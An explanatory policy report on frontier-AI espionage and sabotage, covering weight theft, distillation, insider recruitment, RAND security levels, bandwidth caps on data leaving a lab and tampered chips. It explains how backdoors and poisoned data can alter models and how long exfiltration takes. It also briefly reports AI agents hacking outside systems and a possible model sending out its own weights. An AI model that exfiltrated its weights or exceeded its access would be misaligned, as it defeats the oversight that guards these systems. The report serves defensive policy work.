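# How states respond to espionage and sabotage against frontier AI

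## What can be stolen or sabotaged, and what a government has to decide

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the systems that companies build on them. A few firms develop these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI in the United States and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba in China. The models write software, find security flaws and speed up research, including research on AI itself, and governments now see them as a source of military and economic strength. A rival state therefore has reason to use espionage (secretly taking information that its holder protects) to catch up, and sabotage (secretly damaging, delaying or altering a project) to hold the other side back.

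Most of the public evidence concerns Chinese operations against American companies, and most of it comes from American officials, legislators, companies and advocacy groups. China disputes at least part of it. When a House committee accused DeepSeek in 2025 of infiltrating American models, a Chinese embassy spokesman called the claims "groundless", as The Washington Times (2025) reported.

### The assets

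A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without the owner's monitoring or usage rules. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, focused on weights because they combine the results of every expensive input: computing power, data and unpublished methods. Rebuilding the model requires all three, but a thief needs only enough computing power to run it and knowledge of its architecture (the layout of its layers), which the thief may be able to infer from the structure of the weights. In an April 2026 letter to nine AI companies, Senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley similarly argued that stolen weights are closer to a finished product than to a blueprint (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector*, 2026). A saboteur who can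 change the weights can ruin the model or plant a backdoor, a hidden feature that lets the saboteur control the model under chosen conditions.

Weights are also large, which helps the defender. A simple example model has one trillion parameters (individual weights), each of which takes up one byte:

1,000,000,000,000 parameters × 1 byte = 1 terabyte

Real models differ in both numbers, but one terabyte is a realistic size, and later sections use it in their calculations. RAND estimated in 2024 that frontier models already took up terabytes. A terabyte fits on a cheap portable drive, but an owner can watch for a transfer of that size out of a guarded network.

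Algorithmic secrets, the unpublished knowledge of how to train or run a model well, have no such protection. A one-page description of a training method is perhaps three kilobytes, about 300 million times smaller than the example model, and an engineer can memorize it and leave. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of language-model performance about every eight months, so the same chips could do nearly three times as much each year. A stolen method improves every model the thief trains afterwards, while stolen weights provide only one model, which goes out of date.

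A stolen training recipe only helps a thief who can train models. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, told investors that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips to train a frontier model and that Huawei could give him 16,000, according to leaked remarks in Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*. A laboratory that short of chips would probably get more from stolen weights than from a stolen recipe, since running a finished model takes far less computing power than training a new one. The main sabotage risk to training methods is a subtle bug in the training code, which wastes a run or leads researchers to conclude that a good method does not work.

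Developers sell model outputs, the answers a model gives its users, but also have reason to protect them because in bulk they make good training material for a competitor's model. A saboteur can corrupt outputs by tampering with the model or cut them off by disabling the service that delivers them. Training data is less exclusive than weights, since developers scrape much of it from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, but a thief can still gain from curated collections and customers' private datasets. Anyone who can insert text into the data may be able to change how the finished model behaves.

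A thief can gain computing power by smuggling chips or by using a false name to get remote access to a data centre. Chips and data centres are also the assets a saboteur can attack most directly, by taking a data centre offline in the middle of a training run. *After Mythos*, a memo on American policy by Rosen and Covino, includes physical infrastructure among the things that need protection, alongside weights, algorithmic insights and training data.

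Staff know a laboratory's secrets and hold the passwords to its systems. A foreign service can recruit them, bribe them, put pressure on their families or frighten them out of their work. In November 2026 American prosecutors charged a Russian national, Igor D'iu, with acting as a foreign agent against a technology and defence company in Palo Alto that allegedly supplied Ukraine. According to The Kyiv Independent's *'Unacceptable attempt at intimidation'* (2026), his contacts allegedly told him to photograph employees' laptop screens in a coffee shop, and he allegedly followed one woman for 30 miles as she drove from the office to San Francisco. The company was not an AI laboratory, but the same methods could also be used against the laboratories' employees, who live in the same area and go to similar coffee shops.

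All of these assets exist in versions the public has never seen. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece, argues that the models companies keep for internal use are the most valuable to steal, because they are more advanced than released ones and may help automate AI research. It also warns that foreign hackers could learn more about these models than the American government knows.

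### Four operations

Copying weights is the closest of the four to ordinary theft. The attacker has to reach the machines that store the weights, by breaking in or using an insider's access, and then move roughly a terabyte of data out without being stopped.

Taking secrets through people requires no large data transfer and often no hacking. The 20 experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted worried most about human intelligence gathering, including from employees who talk too freely at conferences and parties. A cruder attempt came to light in October 2026, when the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) announced charges against an OpenAI employee for intercepting conversations, not for spying for a state. The Western Journal's *Saudi National Caught by FBI Hiding Bug in Toilet Paper*, citing the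 department and the company, reports that the engineer allegedly plugged a recorder into a USB port behind the television in an executive conference room, and that OpenAI's security team found it in a sweep about two days later. OpenAI reported no sign that he had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. It is a common research method, and developers use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is over competitors who do it at scale against the provider's terms. Such a competitor sends a model millions of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones, all without access to the weights. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026), reporting jointly with the House's select committee on China, wrote that federal investigations had found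 major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to distill American models. How much they gain is uncertain. When Moonshot's Kimi K3 alarmed Washington in July 2026, Transformer pointed out that nobody outside the company knew how much of the model's ability came from distillation and how much from its developers' own ingenuity.

Sabotage takes nothing. The attacker deletes the saved copies of a half-trained model, corrupts the data, plants a bug or cuts the power.

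People often conflate these operations. Mahmood (2026), in *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, a brief from the America First Policy Institute, treats distillation, theft and sabotage as parts of one coordinated Chinese campaign, but his evidence is much stronger for some parts than for others. For distillation, he cites reports from several American developers. For insider theft, he cites the January 2026 conviction of former Google employee Linwei Ding. For the theft of weights, he relies on unnamed insiders who believe it happens regularly. For tampering with American models, he cites experiments by researchers and a prediction that China will try it. A government that accepted his whole account would be acting on its weakest claim with a confidence that only the evidence for its strongest claim justifies.

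The most important distinction for policy is between theft and sabotage. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place and working, so the owner may never notice. Even if the owner does notice, the theft can't be reliably undone, because no government can be sure that it has destroyed every copy of a file. It can only limit the use of the stolen model or discourage further thefts. Secrets that someone has memorized are just as hard to take back. Distillation is a little different, because the copier needs new answers each time the original model improves, and the developer can cut off the accounts used to get them.

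Sabotage causes damage that is easy to mistake for an ordinary fault. Training runs fail and data centres lose power without foreign interference, and a competent saboteur will try to make the damage look like one of these faults. The owner can often repair it by restoring a clean copy, provided that somebody realises what happened and can tell when the tampering began. After a suspected theft, investigators ask what was taken and who has it, but after suspected sabotage they first have to establish whether there was an attacker at all. Mistaking an attack for a bug lets the attack continue, while the opposite error may lead their government to punish a country that did nothing.

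### The attackers

Intelligence services are the most capable attackers, but not the only ones. RAND sorts operations into five classes of "operational capacity" and matches its security levels to them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reuse these classes.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Typical attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional skill | Days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists |
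| OC2 | One capable professional | Weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual hackers looking for easy targets |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Months | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 specialists | A year | Up to $10 million | State-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists | Years | Up to $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

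Insiders are in the same class as criminal gangs, despite having far less money, because they already have access that an outsider would have to gain. An insider may also be working for someone in a higher class.

Criminals can sell what they steal from AI companies, so a state may end up with stolen data even if it had no part in the theft. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes two intrusions at Fireworks, a firm that runs AI models for other businesses. In the first, a financially motivated group stole billing information and digital credentials. In the second, attackers came in through an outside cloud provider, reached the company's development machines and took datasets.

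Companies, and individuals who steal on their behalf, are the hardest attackers to classify because they may act on a state's orders, with its tolerance or without its knowledge. Mahmood writes that Ding collaborated with Chinese intelligence officers. Banks and Grassley claim less in their letter. They write that Chinese policies to build up the AI industry motivated him, and that Chinese state programmes offer researchers abroad salaries and laboratory space for bringing their knowledge home. A government would be responding to an intelligence operation on Mahmood's account, but on Banks and Grassley's it would be responding to a state that pays well for imported knowledge without checking its source, which calls for a different complaint and probably a different remedy.

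An investigator who sees an unusual transfer leaving a laboratory can no longer assume that a person ordered it, because an AI model may have acted on its own. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported that their own AI agents hacked into outside systems, and the two senators asked each company what it would do if a model tried to send out its own weights.

### What is publicly known

RAND knew of at least one leak of a model that was among the best of its day, and arguably a second. It cites press reports on a Meta language model that appeared online in 2023 and on a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Neither leak is known to have been espionage. By contrast, there have been many complaints of distillation and a smaller number of cases against insiders.

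These counts do not reliably rank how often each thing happens. Developers can see distillation in their own account records, and insider cases become public when prosecutors bring charges. A skillful theft of weights by an intelligence service would leave no such records and lead to no charges. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. That is a reason to distrust a short list of cases, but it is not evidence that weights have been stolen. The insiders whom Mahmood cites state a belief without identifying an incident.

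On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley and is the senior Democrat on the House's select committee on China, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* (Alper, Reuters) reports that he asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to weights, and for details of each company's security measures. He warned that China could erase the American lead with a single click if it stole an advanced model's weights, and that a hostile group outside any state's control could use them to endanger all of humanity. The companies and the Chinese embassy did not immediately comment. Even a senior member of the committee that deals with this threat was relying on letters to private companies to learn whether anyone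 had ever stolen a model's weights.

### The decisions, in order

A government must first decide how much protection to demand, pay for or supply. Mahmood argues that companies will spend too little on their own, because much of the harm from a foreign theft falls on the country rather than the firm. The Cipher Brief adds that private companies lack the government's tools and legal powers against other states. Rosen and Covino propose technical standards for high-security data centres. They would also have the National Security Agency offer developers the same threat-detection help it already gives other industries.

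Chips, software, data and ready-made models come from suppliers all over the world. The next decision is which of them to inspect before relying on them, and how thoroughly.

Then the government has to find out that something has happened, usually from a company. Banks and Grassley asked each of the nine firms whether it had a policy of notifying the government about a suspected theft and, if not, why. The government also has to share information with companies, since an intelligence agency may learn of an operation before the victim does. Rosen and Covino propose making the Office of the Director of National Intelligence the central point for sharing in both directions.

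How confident a government must be in its attribution, the judgement of who carried out an operation and on whose behalf, depends on what it wants to do next. It can expose the culprit in public, at the risk of revealing how it knows. Prosecution requires evidence that can stand up in open court and a defendant whom the police can reach. Trade controls can rest on less, such as adding an organisation to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which means it needs a licence to receive controlled American goods. Retaliation against another state requires the most certainty, because a mistake could start a conflict. Talks require the least, and a government can hold them before anything has happened. Early steps also limit later ones. If a laboratory keeps poor records, its government may know that a model is gone but have no evidence to show a court or an ally.

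### Deterrence by denial and by punishment

A government would rather the attack never came, and it has two ways to discourage one. Deterrence by denial makes the attack unlikely to succeed. Deterrence by punishment threatens a cost afterwards. A simple model shows how they differ. An attacker who weighs costs and gains goes ahead if

*pG > c + aL*

where *p* is the chance of success, *G* the value of the prize, *c* the cost of the attempt, *a* the chance that the victim identifies the attacker and acts, and *L* the loss that the victim then inflicts. Denial lowers *p* and raises *c*. Punishment raises *a* and *L*.

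Suppose a stolen model is worth $400 million, an estimate that Mahmood cites for the largest training runs of 2024, and the attempt costs $10 million, the ceiling for an OC4 operation. With an even chance of success, the attacker can expect a net gain of $190 million. If the victim has a one-in-five chance of identifying the attacker and acting on it, the punishment has to cost the attacker more than $950 million to make the attempt unprofitable on average. Better security can do the same without punishment if it cuts the chance of success below 2.5 per cent. These probabilities are invented, and a state may value a frontier model at many times its training cost. If the model were worth ten times as much, security would have to cut the chance of success below 0.25 per cent.

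Repeated attempts make the theft of weights even harder to prevent, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, across all their targets. If one of them aimed 50 at a single developer, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of success, it would have about a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

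Denial works even if nobody ever identifies the attacker, whereas punishment depends on attribution and on the attacker believing in it beforehand. Governments still lean towards punishment for distillation, since a developer can't withhold the answers it sells. *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*, in The Straits Times, describes a House bill of April 2026 that would have the government identify the copiers in China and Russia and consider sanctions against them. Punishment is weakest as a deterrent to sabotage, because the attacker expects the victim to spend the first weeks looking for a software bug.

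## Protecting developers, their staff and their models

Private companies own most frontier AI, so a government that wants deterrence by denial depends largely on their security teams. It can offer the companies help, attach conditions to its contracts, impose legal duties or build its own secure facilities. For any of these, it needs a way to describe how much security is enough, and most discussions of this use a scale that RAND published in 2024.

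### RAND's scale

RAND interviewed about 30 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry and compiled 38 "attack vectors", or ways of getting closer to a model's weights. They fall into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code on the developer's machines, usually through a software flaw
- stealing or guessing passwords and other credentials
- breaking the access-control system itself
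- going around that system, for example by finding a less secure copy of the weights
- attacks specific to AI, such as reconstructing a model from its answers
- reaching data by unusual routes, such as wiretaps or the faint signals that hardware gives off
- physical entry, from a planted device to an armed break-in
- compromising suppliers
- human intelligence, such as bribery, extortion or placing a spy in a job

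Many of these are separate ways to reach the same target, so spending more on one defence doesn't make up for neglecting another. A breach at the password manager LastPass started with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer. The vendor had released a fix for the flaw more than two years earlier.

The experts also scored how feasible each vector was for each of the five attacker classes, OC1 to OC5. Eight vectors were probably out of reach for the three weaker classes but feasible for states, so a company that worries only about criminals has no reason to defend against them.

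RAND then defined five security levels, each named for the attacker it should stop. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Multifactor login, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists (OC2) | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
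| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Access to weights only through software that resists copying, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber powers (OC4) | Hardware limits on outgoing data, protection of weights while in use, vetting of investors, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, protection equivalent to Top Secret, eight independent layers |

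The definitions become more cautious at the higher levels. An SL3 system is defined as one that can "likely" stop its attackers, and an SL5 system as one that somebody could plausibly claim stops its attackers. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop everyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, with some insisting on a number in the low tens. A government could therefore require SL2 with some confidence, but a law requiring the SL5 measures would rest on contested guesses about whether they work.

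### Where developers stand

Outsiders don't know which level any developer has reached. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, a co-lead of the SL5 Task Force (a non-profit group that works with the laboratories on the top level) said that nobody states this publicly. She also said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops. RAND's benchmark doesn't allow that at SL2, so some developers apparently lacked a fairly basic measure at the time. One remark from 2025 is weak evidence of current practice, but later publications are not much more specific. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues (2026) say only that most frontier developers "might already" be taking the measures at the lower levels.

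NIST (2025), the American standards institute, reported that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), working with Britain's AI Security Institute, had identified security issues in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. Both companies described improvements they had made as a result. That shows the testing was useful, but it doesn't establish where either company falls on the scale.

In 2024 RAND thought SL5 was not yet possible. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from the Task Force, is the most detailed plan since then for reaching it. Its named contributors include the security chief of OpenAI and the deputy security chief of Anthropic. Its goal is for laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. The draft concentrates on what takes years to arrange, such as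 buildings and chips.

The design starts with a network with no connection to the outside world. Inside it are "weight enclaves", each confined to one building, where machines run only tested and signed code. Staff need the highest of five grades of vetting to enter secure areas unescorted, and they work there in pairs. Current hardware falls short. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on a separate processor for part of their protection, and commercial chip makers do not claim that their products can resist an attacker with physical access. Thiergart and colleagues also leave open whether private vetting can ever be good enough and whether anyone can secure long-distance links between sites against a state.

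SL5 is easier to reach in facilities that only run trained models. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that builders could construct such facilities to SL5 today with proven technology, such as "data diodes" that let information travel in only one direction. This is compatible with the pessimism of 2024, because a finished model can run on fixed code with few people near it, whereas researchers change their code all the time. A government could probably guard its own copy of a model at SL5 before any developer could do its research at that level.

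Governments still have no settled standard to enforce. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy complained in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* that no security standard existed specifically for AI data centres, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compared existing standards with the threat from states and sophisticated insiders. In July 2026 NIST published a first draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), which the law firm Wiley described in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) as an analysis of threats and gaps with basic recommendations. The agenda of a NIST workshop that month lists the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3 and a framework from CAISI in a single session (NIST, 2026).

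### Limiting what can leave

The most distinctive protection for weights relies on their size. Thiergart and colleagues would put hardware at the edge of each enclave that caps how fast data can leave, whatever the software inside is doing. The one-terabyte example model contains 8 trillion bits, so the time needed to copy it out depends on the cap as follows:

8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 1,000,000,000 bits per second = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours

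8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 1,000,000 bits per second = 8,000,000 seconds, or about 93 days

A theft of model weights that takes three months at 1 megabit per second could be finished in about two hours at 1 gigabit per second.

The cap is most useful for giving defenders time to notice a theft. A three-month delay is not safe on its own, since an OC4 operation can last a year. To make the theft take a full year, the cap would have to be about a quarter of a megabit per second. A thief could also shrink the file first by storing each parameter in half a byte instead of a whole one, which would cut 93 days to about 46 but make the model somewhat worse. These figures assume that the thief uses the whole connection, though, and someone in the company would probably notice if legitimate work stopped getting through for months.

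A bandwidth limit of 1 megabit per second still lets through about 20,000 English words a second, at six bytes per word. That's plenty for research staff reading a model's answers, but far too little for a popular public chatbot. RAND's experts argued heatedly about this measure. Some called it extremely useful and cheap, while others called it ineffective and harmful to ordinary use. I suspect they had different uses in mind.

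Thiergart and colleagues accept that the cap works only if the model is much larger than the outputs people need from it. To save capacity, they suggest removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted drives. Spies could target the couriers, and training one model across several sites may become impossible. The cap therefore suits unreleased models better than those a company sells online.

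The cap on outgoing data does not protect algorithmic secrets. A three-kilobyte description of a training method would pass through the slower connection in about a fortieth of a second. The cap also can't stop distillation, which uses answers the developer sells, or sabotage, which involves harmful code or data coming in.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out a separate five-level scale for protecting secrets. It covers 44 attack vectors, including reading a screen over someone's shoulder and questioning former employees. Its main defence is compartmentalization, which limits how much any one person knows. At level 2, teams informally limit sensitive work to people who need it. Level 3 introduces formal compartments with lists of authorised members, and level 4 separates them with encryption. At level 5, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Staff also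 face travel restrictions and work only at approved sites, where they may have to live.

### American help for willing companies

In the United States, the main instrument is section 4(c) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June. It gave the Pentagon, the Department of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Agency (NSA) 120 days, until 3 October, to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to secure the most advanced American AI, including against distillation. Companies can decline, and the agencies can choose which forms of help to offer, because the memorandum lists them as things the partnerships "may include".

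States can share threat intelligence with AI developers. An agency that has seen a foreign group's tools can tell a laboratory what to look for, if someone there is allowed to hear it. States can also run joint red-team exercises with developers, in which friendly experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. RAND's SL4 benchmark calls for testers with intelligence-agency experience, and a company may struggle to hire them.

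Government help with vetting staff may be the hardest kind for developers to replace. Thiergart and colleagues describe their vetting scheme as the closest a private scheme can feasibly get to government clearances, and suggest that developers may need classified contracts or a new law to do better. The memorandum doesn't say what the vetting would involve, whose consent it would need or what would happen to an employee who failed.

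The section also covers research that companies cannot do alone, better physical and cyber security for data centres, and technical support like that given to defence contractors. Agencies are to coordinate their outreach to companies "when practicable", so a laboratory could still receive several uncoordinated offers.

There is some evidence of activity, but it doesn't establish that the agencies met the deadline. The NSA centre named in section 4(c) has a public page, titled *Super Intelligence Security Center* after the administration's new name for AI. The NSA invites companies to become partners there but doesn't name any. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes an arrangement between the NSA and Anthropic in which cleared specialists help evaluate and harden commercial models, but presents it as a precedent for the memorandum, not a result of it. Section 4(c) requires no public report,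 and agencies would have reasons to keep the details secret, so outsiders may be unable to tell a working programme from a neglected one.

Other American programmes test developers' models but do not directly protect their weights. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI joined OpenAI and Anthropic in voluntary agreements that let CAISI test models before release. An executive order of 2 June 2026 told the NSA to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber abilities and invited developers to submit their most powerful models up to 30 days before wider release, according to SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026). These tests help officials decide which models most need protection.

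Voluntary help depends on developers trusting the government, and the same memorandum strains that trust. It orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, one of which is that no supplier should be able to disable a system the military depends on. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, by former officials Nguyen and Horowitz, connects this to a dispute in which Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model for lethal autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A developer that fears similar treatment may hesitate to let government specialists into its networks.

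### Europe, Britain and China

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to ensure adequate cybersecurity for those models and their physical infrastructure. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine providers a year later.

Companies can sign the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must set a security goal that names the attackers they intend to stop, including outsiders who do not work for a state, insiders and "other expected threat actors". Protecting against the first two corresponds roughly to SL3. The code does not explicitly require protection against foreign intelligence services, although a developer could hardly claim not to expect them. The Act applies to models placed on the EU market, so a model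 that a company keeps for its own research in California may fall outside it.

Britain relies mainly on advice. Its National Cyber Security Centre published guidelines for secure AI development with American and other partners in 2023, and in January 2025 the government issued a voluntary code of practice for the cybersecurity of AI, with 13 principles covering a system's whole life. The National Protective Security Authority, part of the domestic intelligence service MI5, advises young technology companies on vetting investors, protecting staff who travel and spotting insider threats. Most of this advice suits an ordinary technology firm better than a laboratory facing an OC5 operation. The AI Security Institute provides more specialised help. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI and Anthropic gave British and American government researchers access to their models, training data and classifiers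 (the filters that block dangerous requests).

China has reportedly restricted travel by people who work in AI. In March 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, for fear that they would reveal secrets or be detained. Those who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and explain afterwards whom they had met. The Information reported the same month that some DeepSeek employees had handed over their passports. If these accounts are right, China was already using a measure that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reserve for their top two levels. Travel restrictions make it harder for foreign intelligence services to approach staff, but they do not prevent those services from hacking developers.

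### Help, contracts, duties and state facilities

Voluntary help is quick to start and easy to adapt, and it spares a government from writing rules about a technology that changes every few months. Its weakness is that if five companies have similar models and only four accept help, an attacker can target the fifth. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, shares Mahmood's doubt that market forces alone will solve the problem.

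Procurement conditions apply only to companies that want government business, and perhaps only to the systems they sell to the government. But they can draw on existing rules, such as the standards for American defence contractors that RAND's SL3 benchmark already includes. A contract can also give a company access to equipment it could not otherwise get, such as the NSA's most trusted encryption devices. So far the White House has focused more on stopping suppliers from switching systems off than on stopping spies from copying them.

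A legal duty also binds companies that would not act voluntarily, but badly chosen rules can do harm. In a study comparing seven American security regimes, RAND warned that overly strict requirements could limit innovation and keep small firms out. They could also reward paperwork rather than security, so a company might pass its audit while an old copy of the weights sits on a forgotten server.

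State-run facilities offer the tightest control. NSPM-11 calls for a plan that includes new high-security computing centres, and RAND's SL5 design would suit them. Such centres can protect the government's own copies of a model, but the developer still has the original and the staff who know how to build the next model.

The most defensible policy combines a legal minimum around SL2, rising to SL3 for the most capable models, with state help above that. Experts broadly agree on what SL2 requires and differ only over details at SL3. Above SL3, companies need things that only a government has, so fining them for lacking those things makes little sense.

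### What tight security costs

Researchers work faster when they can try code immediately, talk to other teams and combine ideas. Strict enclaves and compartments restrict all three. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted mostly agreed that the top security levels were necessary against states and very expensive, but disagreed about whether any particular secret was worth that protection. Because methods improve so fast, a laboratory whose security slows its research enough could lose more of its lead from the delay than from theft.

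Vetting to government standards could also exclude many researchers. American security clearances generally go only to citizens, and the laboratories employ many people from abroad, including from China. Someone who loses access to the main project may take their knowledge to a competitor or back to their home country. Laboratories would lose less talent if they restricted access by role instead of nationality, so that a foreign researcher could work on a model without being able to copy its weights, but this would protect weights better than ideas.

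SL5 rules would also reduce outside scrutiny. CAISI and the British institute found flaws because the companies gave them access. Under SL5, testers would have to work inside the secure site, probably with clearances, and might be unable to publish what they found. A developer could use secrecy to hide unsafe behaviour or poor security. Governments can reduce this problem by clearing independent testers in advance, but the public would still have to trust people whose evidence it could not see.

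### The nuclear precedent

People who want governments to guard AI much more closely often point to the atomic bomb. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a legal category called restricted data, covering "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", the production of fissionable material and its use to generate power. The Atomic Energy Commission could release information it judged safe to publish, but all other information in these areas was secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even if that person was a private scientist working without government money. Lawyers call this "born secret". Access required an FBI investigation, and passing restricted data to a foreign power with intent to injure the United States could carry the death penalty.

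Three conditions made such a regime workable. First, the state owned nearly everything, because the Act gave the Commission ownership of fissionable material and of the plants that produced it in quantity. Second, most of the sensitive work took place at a few sites, such as Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and Hanford. Third, a bomb required scarce uranium or plutonium, which a foreign scientist who learned the design still needed years of industrial effort to produce. Even so, the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, helped by spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs.

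AI offers much less of each. Nguyen writes that American national security depends on AI infrastructure that the government does not own. AI development is spread across competing companies, their offices and rented data centres, and much of the underlying science is public. Advanced chips are the nearest thing to a scarce material, but companies sell them in large numbers for ordinary purposes, and a thief who has a model's weights needs relatively few chips to run it. Unlike plutonium, the weights can be copied at almost no cost.

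A born-secret rule would suit AI methods poorly, because researchers in several countries would keep discovering the same methods independently and American law would silence only those within its reach. The physical side of the nuclear regime transfers better. A developer can keep model weights in a few places, so guarded buildings, checks on staff and strict accounting for every copy make sense.

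A later nuclear rule may be a more useful precedent than the 1946 Act. Regulators require the private companies that run American nuclear power plants to defend against a defined threat of armed attackers and insiders. The companies do not have to design against attacks by an "enemy of the United States", which are the government's responsibility. An AI version might make companies responsible for stopping OC3 attackers and the state responsible for the rest. The state would find its part harder than with power plants, because an army can stand between a plant and a foreign force, while a foreign hacker reaches a laboratory through the laboratory's own network, where the government has no presence unless the company invites it.

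## Checking chips, software, data and models for tampering

AI laboratories use chips, code and data made by others. A saboteur can alter these before delivery without breaking into a laboratory's network, and the laboratory's own staff will install them. Governments can inspect what they and their laboratories buy, or refuse to buy from suppliers they distrust. Inspection works best for ordinary software and worst for trained models, because nobody can yet determine everything a model will do by examining its weights.

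| Stage | What a saboteur could change | What an inspector can check | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Circuit designs, the manufacturing process, built-in software | Samples under a microscope, test results | A few extra circuits in a chip nobody has cut open |
| Servers and data-centre equipment | Circuit boards, remote-management controllers, power and cooling controls | Boards, built-in software, delivery records, network traffic | Functions the vendor never documented |
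| Software libraries | Source code, build tools, updates | Code, signatures, whether a rebuild gives the same program | Malicious code that a trusted developer has disguised |
| Training data | Web pages, code repositories, contractors' work | Sources, samples, known triggers | A few hundred documents among billions |
| Finished models | The weights, or the training that produced them | Whether the file has changed, behaviour, internal activity | Behaviour that waits for an unknown trigger |

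### Chips

AI chip designers license ready-made circuits from other firms, a foundry such as Taiwan's TSMC manufactures the chips, and other companies package and test them. Someone at any of these stages could add a circuit that leaks a secret key or disables the chip when it receives a particular input. Nvidia's Blackwell chips have 208 billion transistors, and a malicious circuit might need only a few thousand. Factory tests check that a chip does what its designers intended, so a chip with a malicious circuit that responds only to a rare input would pass them.

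To find extra circuits, an inspector has to strip a chip layer by layer and photograph it, which destroys it. In 2023, researchers at Ruhr University Bochum and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy tried this on four chips and found 37 of 40 deliberate differences between the chips and their design files. All three misses were on the chip with the smallest features, and the features on frontier AI chips are much smaller. If a saboteur altered only some of the chips in a shipment, a clean sample is also weak evidence that the rest are clean.

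These limits make accusations about chips hard to settle. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with American export limits. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, but published no technical evidence. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors or "kill switches" for shutting them down remotely. Its security chief, David Reber, argued that building in such features would help hackers. Within weeks, news organisations reported that Chinese authorities had discouraged companies from buying the H20 and that Nvidia had told suppliers to pause work on it. In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology firms to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for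 China.

China also wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips, so it had reason to act as it did whether or not officials believed the allegation. Nvidia had no practical way to prove that the chips were clean. Publishing the design would give away its most valuable secrets and would still not show that the foundry had followed the design.

The tracking features that worried Beijing are mainly a proposal against smuggling. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a way to verify the location of export-controlled chips. In one design, a trusted server sends a chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres a second, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be. For a round trip of 10 milliseconds:

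200,000 km per second × 0.01 seconds ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

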